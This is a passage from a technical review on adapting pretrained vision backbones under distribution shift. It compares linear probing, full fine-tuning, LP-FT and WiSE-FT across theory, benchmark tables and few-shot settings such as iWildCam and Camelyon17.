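All five networks fit the training input perfectly. When the head starts at 1, the error is already zero, so the gradients are zero and the weights don't change. LP-FT is based on this idea. Linear probing first produces a head that needs little further change, so fine-tuning should then change the features only slightly.

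### What the theorems establish

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. Let the true function be $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, with overall weights $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$, and let the pretrained backbone $B_0$ be within a distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$. At every moment $t$ of fine-tuning from a head $v_0$, the OOD error satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right),$$

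where $\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|$ measures how far the starting head is from the true one. $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the OOD inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is their spread in the direction where they vary least. $R_0$ is the set of directions the pretrained features respond to, and $S^\perp$ is the set of directions missing from the training inputs. The cosine is large when inputs from the missing directions can produce every combination of features.

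In the worked example, with a starting head of 0, perfect features and OOD inputs that vary equally in all directions, the bound is $0.8 \times \tfrac14 = 0.20$, fairly close to the actual error of 0.27. (Strictly, the theorem requires a third input number, which can have zero weight everywhere.) A small bound does not guarantee a small error, however. With a starting head of −1, the bound is zero because $\varphi$ depends on squares, although the network's output on $(0, 1)$ has the wrong sign.

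The proof extends the reasoning in the example. The features in the missing directions never change, so the network's outputs there can be correct only if its head comes close to the true head. A random head starts far from the true head, so it would have to change a lot. But $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant during training, so a large change in the head forces a large change in the features of the training inputs, which makes the outputs for those inputs wrong. The network therefore errs on some inputs whether or not its head comes close to the true head.

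The term $-\epsilon$ weakens the bound as the pretrained features get worse, and with poor enough features the theorem gives no useful bound. The case for linear probing also depends on good features. As $B_0$ approaches $B_\star$, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to that of full fine-tuning goes to zero.

With imperfect features, full fine-tuning has lower ID error than linear probing. Linear probing can adjust only $k$ numbers, and if the training inputs span more than $k$ directions, in general no head fits all the training examples. Full fine-tuning can change the features until a head fits.

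The theorem about LP-FT is much weaker because it covers only perfect features, where linear probing already finds the true head and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues describe it as a first cut. The evidence for LP-FT with realistic features is therefore experimental.

### Ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts. They usually tried six learning rates each for full fine-tuning and LP-FT, but only three on ImageNet, and used ID validation images to choose settings and decide when to stop training. On ImageNet, they ran each stage of LP-FT for five passes and full fine-tuning for ten, so that both used the same amount of computation. The Entity-30 dataset is related to Living-17 but has 30 broad categories, such as fruit and insects. Its test images also show unfamiliar subtypes.

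| Shift | Backbone | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | MoCo-v2, ImageNet | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2, ImageNet | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2, ImageNet | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2, ImageNet | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| FMoW, by continent | MoCo, satellite images | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
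| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet to V2, R, Sketch and A (average) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 58.1% | about 60.6% |
| **Average of all ten shifts** | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Average ID accuracy was 85.1% for full fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT. Full fine-tuning was therefore about two points more accurate than linear probing on ID data, but about seven points less accurate under shift. It beat linear probing under only two shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 (71.5% to 69.7% on the latter). Each of these test sets closely replicates the data used for fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data covers most of the feature directions in the test set, and under the theory linear probing should have no advantage.

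Linear probing's lead averages seven points but differs greatly between backbones. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, all tested with CLIP, account for nearly 90% of that average, with gaps of 18 to 24 points. On the four shifts tested with an ImageNet-pretrained backbone, the average difference between the two methods is zero. If we exclude CIFAR-10.1, which is a near-replica of CIFAR-10, linear probing leads by an average of 3.2 points on the other three. For a team with an ImageNet backbone, 3.2 points is a more realistic estimate of the benefit than seven.

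Part of the difference seems to come from the backbone rather than the dataset. On Living-17, linear probing beat full fine-tuning by 4.4 points with MoCo-v2, 11.3 with a CLIP ResNet-50 and 6.1 with a CLIP ViT-B/16. DomainNet is also unusual because full fine-tuning was five points worse than linear probing even on new sketches from the training source, so overfitting to the roughly 20,000 training images probably contributed to its lower accuracy under shift.

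LP-FT performs best overall. Higher ID accuracy does not fully explain its advantage. When LP-FT and full fine-tuning both reached 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%. However, LP-FT's ID accuracy on FMoW was 4.7 points below full fine-tuning's, and its OOD accuracy on Living-17 with the two CLIP backbones was about 1.5 points below linear probing's.

Other ways of limiting changes to the backbone helped less than LP-FT. In a separate comparison on Living-17, full fine-tuning reached 77.7% on the unfamiliar subtypes. Using a learning rate ten times higher for the head raised this to 80.4%, and penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights, to 80.0%. Freezing the backbone and training a second network beside it gave 81.0%, below LP-FT's 82.6%.

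### Tests of the mechanism

Overfitting alone does not seem to explain why full fine-tuning does worse under shift, because choosing a better stopping point helps only a little. When Kumar and colleagues used labelled OOD images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning improved from 59.3% to 61.3% on average, while linear probing, tuned the same way, reached 67.1%. FMoW was an exception, with full fine-tuning at 40.2% and linear probing at 37.1%. The other results support the claim that no stage of full fine-tuning matches linear probing under a large shift. This claim is stronger than Andreassen and colleagues' finding that effective robustness fades late in fine-tuning.

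They also measured how far each image's features moved during training. If feature distortion is occurring, features must move farther for ID images than for OOD images, and LP-FT should reduce the movement for both.

| Fine-tuning set | Full fine-tuning, ID images | Full fine-tuning, OOD images | LP-FT, ID images | LP-FT, OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
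| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| FMoW | 4.87 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The numbers are average distances multiplied by 100. Backbones produce features of different sizes, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Including CIFAR-10, ID features moved further in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was full fine-tuning on FMoW.

This is weaker support than it might seem from the nine-out-of-ten count. In the linear model, features in the missing directions do not move at all, but on all four datasets in the table, full fine-tuning moved OOD features at least three-quarters as far as ID features. The mechanism in a deep network must therefore be a weaker version of the theorem's, in which the features of unfamiliar images change somewhat less, or change differently.

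The difference between full fine-tuning and LP-FT is much larger, with movements about 9 to 1,000 times smaller under LP-FT. Some of that reduction probably comes from the learning rate, since the rates that gave LP-FT the best ID accuracy tended to be lower.

### When the pretrained features are not good enough

Kumar and colleagues replaced MoCo-v2 with a MoCo-v1 backbone that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. On Living-17's unfamiliar subtypes, the accuracy of linear probing fell from 82% to 66%, while that of full fine-tuning fell only from 78% to 71%, making it the better method. Linear probing loses more accuracy with a poor backbone because it cannot improve the features.

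"Good" here means good for the particular task. Kumar and colleagues used satellite and CLIP backbones for FMoW and DomainNet because they thought full fine-tuning might outperform linear probing there with an ImageNet backbone. It is therefore unclear which method would work better for a camera-trap team with an ImageNet backbone, since ImageNet has plenty of animals but few dim infrared frames.

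Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, provide a good test of this condition on DomainNet. They adapted a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21K to one style of image and tested it on the others. Of seven training methods, linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61% (±5), and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73% (±2). With CLIP, linear probing had beaten full fine-tuning on DomainNet by 24 points. The reversal is in the direction the theory would predict, but the pretraining data may not explain all of it, because the two studies also differ in architecture and training images.

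Small differences in training can also matter. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) repeated the three-way comparison on CIFAR-10, Living-17 and DomainNet with the same kinds of backbone that Kumar's group used.

| Fine-tuning set | Accuracy | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ID | 95.4% | 91.4% | 94.4% |
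| CIFAR-10 | OOD (average of two sets) | 87.5% | 81.9% | 86.8% |
| Living-17 | ID | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| Living-17 | OOD | 71.7% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet | ID | 76.1% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| DomainNet | OOD | 45.2% | 80.1% | 79.9% |

The Living-17 and DomainNet results agree with the original ones. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning now beat linear probing on both STL and CIFAR-10.1, so linear probing's original 2.7-point advantage on STL was not reproduced under a second laboratory's training settings.

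Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ in how much the backbone has to change. They measured the similarity between pretrained and adapted features, where 1 means no change. After LP-FT, it was 0.99 on Living-17 and 0.92 on DomainNet, but 0.79 on CIFAR-10, whose tiny images look little like the photographs the backbone was pretrained on. Living-17 is an easy case for a frozen backbone because its images come from ImageNet, the backbone's pretraining data.

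To make LP-FT work well on Living-17 and DomainNet, Trivedi and colleagues had to use very low learning rates, between 0.0000003 and 0.00001, and freeze the normalization layers' parameters. At higher rates, fine-tuning can move the network too far from the linear-probing solution and lose the benefit of starting there.

### Shortcuts, confidence and unfamiliar objects

Besides distorting features, training every layer can hurt through simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to rely on the simplest pattern that predicts the label, even when a more complicated one would hold up better. Trivedi and colleagues tested for this bias with images that joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. Each class had its own digit, such as 2 for birds, and the digit matched the photograph's class in 95%, 99% or all of the training images. The test images paired STL photographs with random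 digits, so only a network that relied on the photograph could do well.

| Training images with the matching digit | From scratch | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18.2% | 60.2% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| 99% | 12.0% | 36.3% | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 77.0% | 75.5% |

The network trained from scratch almost ignored the photographs. Full fine-tuning had at least 97.9% accuracy while the digits still matched. When they no longer matched, its accuracy fell by 38 points after training with 95% matching digits, and by more than 60 points after training with stronger correlations. Linear probing reached 77% or more using the pretrained features, so full fine-tuning had moved the network away from information it already had. With 95% matching digits, a moderate change to the backbone helped, and LP-FT did best. With stronger correlations, LP-FT's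 fine-tuning stage slightly increased reliance on the digit.

This seems to conflict with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' result that LP-FT did not protect against a misleading tint. One possible reason is that an ImageNet backbone's features represent the content of a photograph much more clearly than a small digit beside it, so the photograph is easier for a linear head to use. A tint or a forest background may be just as easy to read from the features as the animal, in which case freezing the backbone would offer little protection. The camera-trap team therefore can't rely on linear probing to keep a classifier from using backgrounds.

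Trivedi and colleagues also tried to make the linear-probing stage less dependent on simple patterns. Two of their variants perturb the features during head training, and a third averages several heads that each use only some of the features. These changes improved LP-FT by at least two points on the digit images. They raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10's shifted test sets from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%, but made almost no difference on Living-17.

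A team may also want things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as confidence that matches the network's accuracy or a warning when an image contains none of the known classes. LP-FT had the best average rank across all the measures that Trivedi and colleagues used, but it was not the best on every one. On Living-17's unfamiliar subtypes, it was the most accurate method but the worst calibrated, with a typical gap of 12.6 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 7.0 for full fine-tuning.

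The difference was much larger for detecting images that belong to no CIFAR-10 class, such as textures, house numbers and random noise. Full fine-tuning scored 1.00 at separating them from ordinary images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. LP-FT scored 0.65 and linear probing 0.62. But on the other two datasets, LP-FT scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning. A wildlife team that wants to catch animals missing from its species list would need to test detection separately.

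### Variation in the training images

Feature distortion depends on which directions the training images lack, so more varied images should favour full fine-tuning. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* with more than seven million rendered images of 3D objects in 54 classes. They could change an object's pose, size, position, lighting colour or background separately. They adapted eleven backbones to objects in a standard setting, then measured how much accuracy dropped on new objects when one factor changed.

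| | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new objects, standard setting | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Average drop when one factor changes | 19.8 points | 20.4 points |
| Drop for a new pose | 42.0 points | 50.0 points |
| Drop for a new background | 26.2 points | 22.1 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning hurts robustness when the training images contain no variation. When the training images varied widely, full fine-tuning usually had a smaller drop than linear probing. The second finding fits the theory well, since varied training images leave fewer missing directions and full fine-tuning can adapt the features to all of that variation.

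The first conclusion is less well supported. The difference of 0.6 points comes entirely from one backbone, a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures. With linear probing, this backbone reached only 21% accuracy in the standard setting, so it had little accuracy to lose. Without it, the average drop is 21.0 points for linear probing and 19.4 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also has the smaller drop for eight of the eleven backbones and higher accuracy on the changed images, about 62% compared with 53%. The drop for new poses is the clearest evidence in favour of linear probing.

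In camera-trap data, the useful variation comes from images of the same species at many cameras, by day and by night. A team with such images has more reason to train every layer than a team whose images of each species all come from one site.

### Later theory

The linear model leaves two things unexplained: why the features of unfamiliar images move at all, and why LP-FT reduces the movement so strongly. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, address the second with the neural tangent kernel, a tool that approximates a network's behaviour during a short stretch of training as linear in its weights. With learning rate $\eta$, the features $\phi(x)$ of any image then change by approximately

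$$\phi(x) - \phi_0(x) \approx \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the difference between the correct label of training example $i$ and the network's initial predicted probabilities for it, and $V_0$ is the initial head. The kernel $\Theta(x, x_i)$ measures how strongly an update on example $i$ changes the features of $x$. In the linear model, it is zero whenever $x$ is orthogonal to the training inputs, which recovers the original result. In a deep network, it is rarely exactly zero, which would explain why OOD features moved considerably in the measurements above.

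According to the formula, the features move less under LP-FT for two reasons. First, a trained head makes better predictions, so $\delta_i$ is smaller. Second, the trained head is larger, so a small change in the features changes the output a lot, and fitting the labels requires less movement. Linear probing with the usual classification loss produces large head weights because the loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. On one text dataset, the size of the head rose from 0.8 to 31 during linear probing and hardly changed during full fine-tuning. When Tomihari and Sato artificially enlarged the head before fine-tuning, the features moved less.

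A large head also makes a network overconfident, which may be why LP-FT was poorly calibrated on Living-17. Dividing all class scores by a constant chosen on validation data corrects much of this overconfidence without changing which class the network predicts. On the same text task, it cut the largest gap between confidence and accuracy from 64 to 14 points. Tomihari and Sato tested only language models, and their formula describes a single pass over the data, so applying it to image networks is an extrapolation.

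The formula also implies that the length of the linear-probing stage controls how much the backbone changes afterwards. If the head already fits the training images perfectly, fine-tuning barely changes the backbone, so *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) recommends stopping linear probing earlier when the task needs new features. Stopping early is risky when the features are already perfect. In the worked example, stopping the head at 0.5 leaves the final output on $(0, 1)$ at 0.59. Because a team rarely knows how good its features are, the paper recommends trying several lengths.

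LP-FT has a more basic weakness if the backbone lacks a feature the task needs. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a small nonlinear network that learned all but one of the necessary features in pretraining. Linear probing then gives the old features the wrong weights, because they have to compensate for the missing one. Fine-tuning from this head does not reach zero test error.

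Their alternative is to train the head so much faster than the backbone that the head is always optimal for the current features. An unused unit with very small weights can then turn towards the missing feature while the pretrained units barely change and the head adjusts its weights. The number of training examples needed is proportional to the input dimension, regardless of how many features pretraining has already supplied. The same number is not enough when training starts from random weights.

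The worked example shows why a faster head helps even when no feature is missing. If $v$ learns ten times as fast as $B_1$, the output on $(0, 1)$ ends at 0.72 instead of 0.53. Doubling the size of the pretrained features while keeping an ordinary learning rate gives 0.75. On Living-17, the tenfold learning rate for the head gave a little over half of LP-FT's gain. Boursier and Flammarion prove their result for test data from the same source as the training data, so it applies to ID accuracy and does not establish robustness under shift.

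*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) also examines the relative size of the layers' weights. In a simplified linear network, small starting weights in the earlier layers let fine-tuning both reuse and refine features, which helps most when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features. Whether a backbone keeps or changes its features therefore depends partly on choices its makers made before pretraining, which a team that downloads it cannot easily alter.

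### Current backbones

Kumar and colleagues expected linear probing's advantage under shift to grow as pretrained features improved. Frozen features have improved since then. *DINOv3* reports 91.1% on ImageNet-R with only the head trained, compared with 70.6% for the frozen CLIP backbone in the 2022 experiments. These results show that linear probing has become a strong option on photographs and drawings, but they don't show that it is better than full fine-tuning, which the comparison does not include.

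Evidence from other kinds of image is mixed. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, LoRA, which makes small additions to frozen weights, beat full fine-tuning at every backbone size when the test images came from other datasets. The paper's explanation, which is close to feature distortion, is that full fine-tuning risks fitting the manipulation traces specific to the training images at the expense of general features. On chest X-rays, by contrast, even the largest frozen DINOv3 did worse than much smaller, fully fine-tuned networks. Medical images are far from DINOv3's pretraining data, so here too the frozen features are probably not good enough.

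LP-FT does not always improve on full fine-tuning with recent backbones either. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found the method generally ineffective when labelled images were scarce.

Linear probing takes little computation and is the first stage of LP-FT anyway, so a camera-trap team can easily compare its ID accuracy with that of full fine-tuning. If the two are close, the frozen features are probably good enough for linear probing or LP-FT to do better than full fine-tuning on new cameras. On Living-17, linear probing with MoCo-v2 trailed full fine-tuning by less than a point in ID accuracy and did better under shift, but with MoCo-v1 it trailed by four points and did worse. This test is only a rough guide, since linear probing on FMoW trailed by seven points in ID accuracy and still did better under shift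 when settings were chosen in the usual way. Testing on labelled frames from a few held-out cameras would be more reliable.

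## Adapting with few labelled images

Most of the evidence on linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT comes from fine-tuning sets of about 20,000 images or more. A team with 1,370 labelled frames must choose among the same methods with far less data for training and testing a network. Singh and colleagues ran the first broad study of robustness at this scale and found that methods that help with a full dataset often don't help with a small one.

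### Small subsets of three datasets

They trained networks on the small subsets of ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon17 described earlier, and on each full dataset. Their iWildCam figures are averages over classes, so a species with one training photograph counts as much as the class of empty frames.

On the small subsets, the baseline networks keep the backbone frozen and train only a classifier on its features. The better type of classifier depends on the dataset. With a small MSN backbone on Camelyon17, logistic regression averaged 69.7% on the unfamiliar hospital, while a classifier that compares only the directions of feature vectors averaged 75.7%. On iWildCam, logistic regression did better, with 20.0% against 14.6%. Singh and colleagues chose one classifier per dataset by ID accuracy. They also trained the direction-based classifier on images with randomly altered colours, which may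 be why it did better on slides that differ mainly in staining.

The baseline networks are instead fully fine-tuned on the full iWildCam and Camelyon17 datasets, which complicates any comparison with the small subsets.

### Which backbone to freeze

The table gives ID and OOD accuracy for mid-sized vision transformers (ViT-B/16), averaged over the three small subsets of each dataset.

| Backbone | ImageNet, ID / OOD | iWildCam, ID / OOD | Camelyon17, ID / OOD |
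|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot classifier | 67.9% / 57.4% | 9.7% / 16.8% | 50.5% / 51.6% |
| CLIP, trained head | 50.8% / 27.5% | 23.8% / 19.1% | 84.9% / 77.3% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21K | – | 16.8% / 16.9% | 85.2% / 81.1% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1K | – | 22.3% / 18.6% | 83.4% / 83.2% |
| MSN, ImageNet-1K | 61.4% / 22.8% | 24.8% / 19.7% | 86.4% / 78.8% |
| DINO, ImageNet-1K | 56.7% / 22.0% | 27.4% / 19.8% | 86.9% / 84.3% |

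Self-supervised transformers usually outperformed both supervised transformers and self-supervised convolutional networks of similar size, but no backbone was best on every dataset. MSN did best on ImageNet and DINO on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, a smaller MSN network had the highest OOD accuracy at 20.0%, but its 0.2-point lead over DINO is too small to rank them.

More pretraining data did not guarantee better frozen features. On Camelyon17, DINO, pretrained only on ImageNet-1K, reached 84.3% on the unfamiliar hospital, against 77.3% for CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. The supervised network pretrained on ImageNet-21K also did worse under shift than the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K, on both iWildCam and Camelyon17, though their training recipes differed.

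### When a few labels make things worse

The first two rows of the table use the same frozen CLIP backbone. On ImageNet's shifted test sets, the head built from text descriptions reached 57.4% and the head trained on labelled photographs reached 27.5%, so the whole 30-point loss comes from the head. Linear probing prevents feature distortion, but the head can still fit badly. A handful of photographs per class gives it little information about what that class looks like in a drawing or from an odd angle, whereas CLIP learned its text vectors from captions of many kinds of picture.

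Whether a team should train on so few labels depends on the dataset. Singh and colleagues conclude that it should not for ImageNet, as the comparison suggests, but that conclusion does not hold for their other two datasets. Zero-shot CLIP is close to guessing on Camelyon17, and on iWildCam it is 2.3 points worse than the trained head on new cameras.

Even on ImageNet, the problem seems to be training the head from scratch rather than using the labels. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) recommends starting linear probing from the zero-shot head, and reports that this and two scaling details considerably improve few-shot results. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, trained such a head on 16 ImageNet images per class. It averaged 60.7% on four shifted test sets, compared with 57.2% for the zero-shot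 classifier it started from. However, a zero-shot classifier with richer text descriptions reached 60.0% without labels, so the labels may add less than better wording does.

Wording is a particular problem for specialised tasks. In one recent few-shot benchmark, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 93% on everyday objects but 39% on mushroom species, many of which have Latin names that rarely occur in captions. A wildlife team should therefore try common names as well as scientific ones before it abandons the zero-shot head.

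### Methods that change rank

Singh and colleagues then tested methods designed to improve robustness, using the frozen or fully fine-tuned MSN network as the reference for $\tau$. They tested LP-FT, WiSE-FT, which averages a network's weights before and after fine-tuning, and Model Soups, which averages the weights of several networks fine-tuned with different settings. They also tested RobustViT, which trains a network to rely on the object rather than the background, but could use it only on ImageNet.

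On ImageNet, these methods seemed to work better with few labels than with many. LP-FT, WiSE-FT and Model Soups raised MSN's OOD accuracy by 1.8 to 5.4 points with every small training subset, but lowered it with all 1.28 million images, Model Soups by as much as 10.6 points. Only RobustViT raised it at every training-set size. Almost all the effective robustness values were also positive.

Each cell in the iWildCam table gives $\rho$ and then $\tau$, in points.

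| Backbone and method | 1,370 frames | 12,973 frames | 25,931 frames | All 129,809 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, LP-FT | −0.6 / +0.3 | −0.3 / +2.6 | −1.0 / +6.2 | −1.4 / −0.2 |
| MSN, WiSE-FT | −1.1 / 0.0 | +3.5 / +4.0 | −2.9 / +3.7 | −3.8 / −5.9 |
| MSN, Model Soups | −1.7 / −0.4 | +2.1 / +3.0 | −0.4 / +5.6 | −0.9 / −0.1 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | +8.5 / +2.6 | +8.5 / −4.5 | +8.5 / −6.6 | +8.5 / −23.2 |
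| CLIP, LP-FT | +3.6 / +6.2 | −0.5 / +3.8 | +1.6 / +6.4 | −3.6 / −6.1 |
| CLIP, Model Soups | +0.6 / +2.6 | −0.2 / +1.4 | +0.2 / +1.5 | +3.2 / −4.8 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | +6.9 / +7.8 | +7.8 / +10.6 | +4.4 / +11.9 | +4.0 / +4.8 |

With MSN, LP-FT's accuracy on new cameras rose steadily as labels were added, from 14.5% to 23.9%, 29.7% and 39.8%. Its lead over a frozen backbone also grew, up to 25,931 frames, where the frozen backbone reached 23.5%. LP-FT shows no lead with the full dataset because the reference there is a fully fine-tuned network, which reached 40.0%. With only 1,370 frames, updating the MSN backbone gained just 0.3 points over freezing it. When Singh and colleagues repeated the test with DINO, the gain at that size was 4.6 points, so the right choice for a very small set also depends on the backbone.

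Many of the $\rho$ values are too small to interpret. The iWildCam baseline differs from the standard networks' actual accuracies by 1.5 points on average, which is more than most of the $\rho$ values for MSN.

On Camelyon17, the methods looked better with many labels than with few.

| Backbone and method | 3,000 patches | 15,000 patches | 30,000 patches | All 302,436 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, LP-FT | +6.0 / +2.4 | 0.0 / −3.1 | +2.1 / +0.9 | −0.5 / +7.5 |
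| MSN, WiSE-FT | +5.6 / +2.4 | −0.4 / −2.7 | +2.3 / +1.8 | +6.2 / +12.7 |
| MSN, Model Soups | +5.9 / +2.9 | −0.2 / −1.9 | +2.7 / +2.8 | −0.4 / +11.7 |
| CLIP, LP-FT | −4.0 / −4.9 | +0.1 / −3.2 | −2.4 / −5.5 | +0.4 / +11.3 |
| CLIP, Model Soups | +2.5 / −2.8 | +4.2 / −0.8 | +5.4 / +4.5 | +5.9 / +9.5 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | +6.6 / +9.6 | +7.6 / +7.5 | +6.8 / +10.6 | +2.9 / +14.2 |

(Singh and colleagues' tables disagree about which CLIP method some of the 3,000-patch results belong to. The values here follow the version that agrees with their repeated runs for WiSE-FT.)

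On Camelyon17, full fine-tuning on all the labelled patches gave little or no improvement over freezing the backbone and using only 3,000. On the unfamiliar hospital, MSN scored 79.1% when frozen with 3,000 patches and 80.1% when fully fine-tuned with a hundred times as many. DINO's score fell from 86.4% to 81.8% between the same two settings. These results favour freezing the backbone, though differences of this size can arise by chance on this dataset.

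The results for LP-FT with CLIP are the least reliable. Two runs on 3,000 patches each gave about 74% and 87% on the unfamiliar hospital, although their ID accuracies were within about a point of each other. Depending on the run, LP-FT would look either harmful or like one of the best methods. Its ID accuracy also fell from 88% to 76% as the training set grew from 3,000 to 30,000 patches, which suggests unsuitable training settings rather than a property of LP-FT.

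### Why WiSE-FT with CLIP is the exception

WiSE-FT with CLIP is the only combination with positive $\rho$ and $\tau$ on all three datasets at every training-set size. On ImageNet, its $\tau$ ranges from +16.4 with the full dataset to +39.2 with one image per class. Singh and colleagues offer no theory for this, but their results suggest a different reason for each dataset.

On ImageNet, the zero-shot classifier is already strong, and averaging keeps most of its ability. On iWildCam, the averaged network scores 22.9% on new cameras, compared with 16.8% for zero-shot CLIP and 19.9% for LP-FT with 1,370 frames. This is presumably because fine-tuning adds knowledge of the frames without erasing all the general knowledge. The averaged network still names fewer than one in four frames correctly when every species has equal weight.

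WiSE-FT averages the original and fine-tuned networks using a mixing weight $\alpha$, where 0 keeps only the original network and 1 keeps only the fine-tuned one. Singh and colleagues tried three values of $\alpha$ and chose the one with the highest in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On Camelyon17, the chosen value resulted in no averaging.

| Mixing weight | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
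| 0 (zero-shot) | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| 1 (fully fine-tuned) | 91.2% | 87.7% |

Averaged over the small subsets, the winning "WiSE-FT" network beat CLIP with a frozen backbone by about 10 points on the unfamiliar hospital. This network is CLIP after ordinary full fine-tuning from its zero-shot head. Freezing the backbone is therefore not always better when labels are few, at least when "few" means 1,500 or more per class.

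The same network also beat LP-FT with CLIP by 8 to 17 points, although both methods train every layer. They differ mainly in the starting head. The zero-shot head is no better than guessing on this task, so its accuracy can't explain the gap, but its size might. Singh and colleagues scaled it by CLIP's temperature, a large constant, and in Tomihari and Sato's theory a larger head lets the network fit the labels with less change to its features. Nobody has tested this explanation on Camelyon17.

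WiSE-FT with CLIP is thus an exception partly because it can become plain fine-tuning where the zero-shot network is useless. But Singh and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using 33,560 labelled validation patches, and a team that can label only 3,000 patches for training will not have that many for validation.

### How much depends on which images get labels

Luo, Zhang and colleagues introduced a benchmark called FEWTRANS in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (March 2026). They first fine-tuned a small DINOv2 network on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, with one image per class. Accuracy depended on which images they drew, with a 95% interval from under 50% to over 80%. Researchers commonly compared methods using only one or a few draws, so which of two methods scored higher could depend on the images drawn.

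FEWTRANS draws 600 small tasks from each of ten datasets. Most tasks have between 2 and 15 classes, with at most ten training images per class, and the number of images varies by class. Averaging over so many tasks reduces the uncertainty to about ±1 point. Every method is tested on the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks helps all of them.

Singh and colleagues report two runs for some methods, but they seem to have used one fixed subset of each size for iWildCam and Camelyon17, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the results depend on which frames or patches were labelled.

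### Choosing settings without spare labels

Training settings are a second source of variation. Across ten one-image tasks from EuroSAT, the best number of passes over the data ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate varied 25-fold for the backbone and 20-fold for the head. On a single task, changing the settings moved accuracy from around 20% to more than 60%.

Most earlier few-shot studies avoided the difficulty by tuning on a large labelled validation set, or even on the test set. Luo and colleagues call this an illusion, because a team with only a few labels can rarely obtain such a validation set. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* argues that if one method uses up to four extra images per class for validation, a fair comparison should give its competitors those images for training. According to *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a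 Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024), accuracy drops when researchers choose settings on a few validation images, and drops further when they have none.

Cross-validation is the usual way to tune without extra labels. It splits the training images into $l$ parts, trains on all but one and tests on the part left out, then repeats this for each part. With $K$ images per class, each run trains on only

$$K\,\frac{l-1}{l}$$

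of them. Five-fold cross-validation with five images per class therefore finds settings suited to four, and judges them on one image per class at a time. With one image per class it is impossible. Luo and colleagues found that it chose clearly worse settings than the best average ones for the dataset, especially with very few images.

Their alternative is not to choose. They train one classifier for each of $N$ combinations of settings and average the class scores $g_i(x)$:

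$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x).$$

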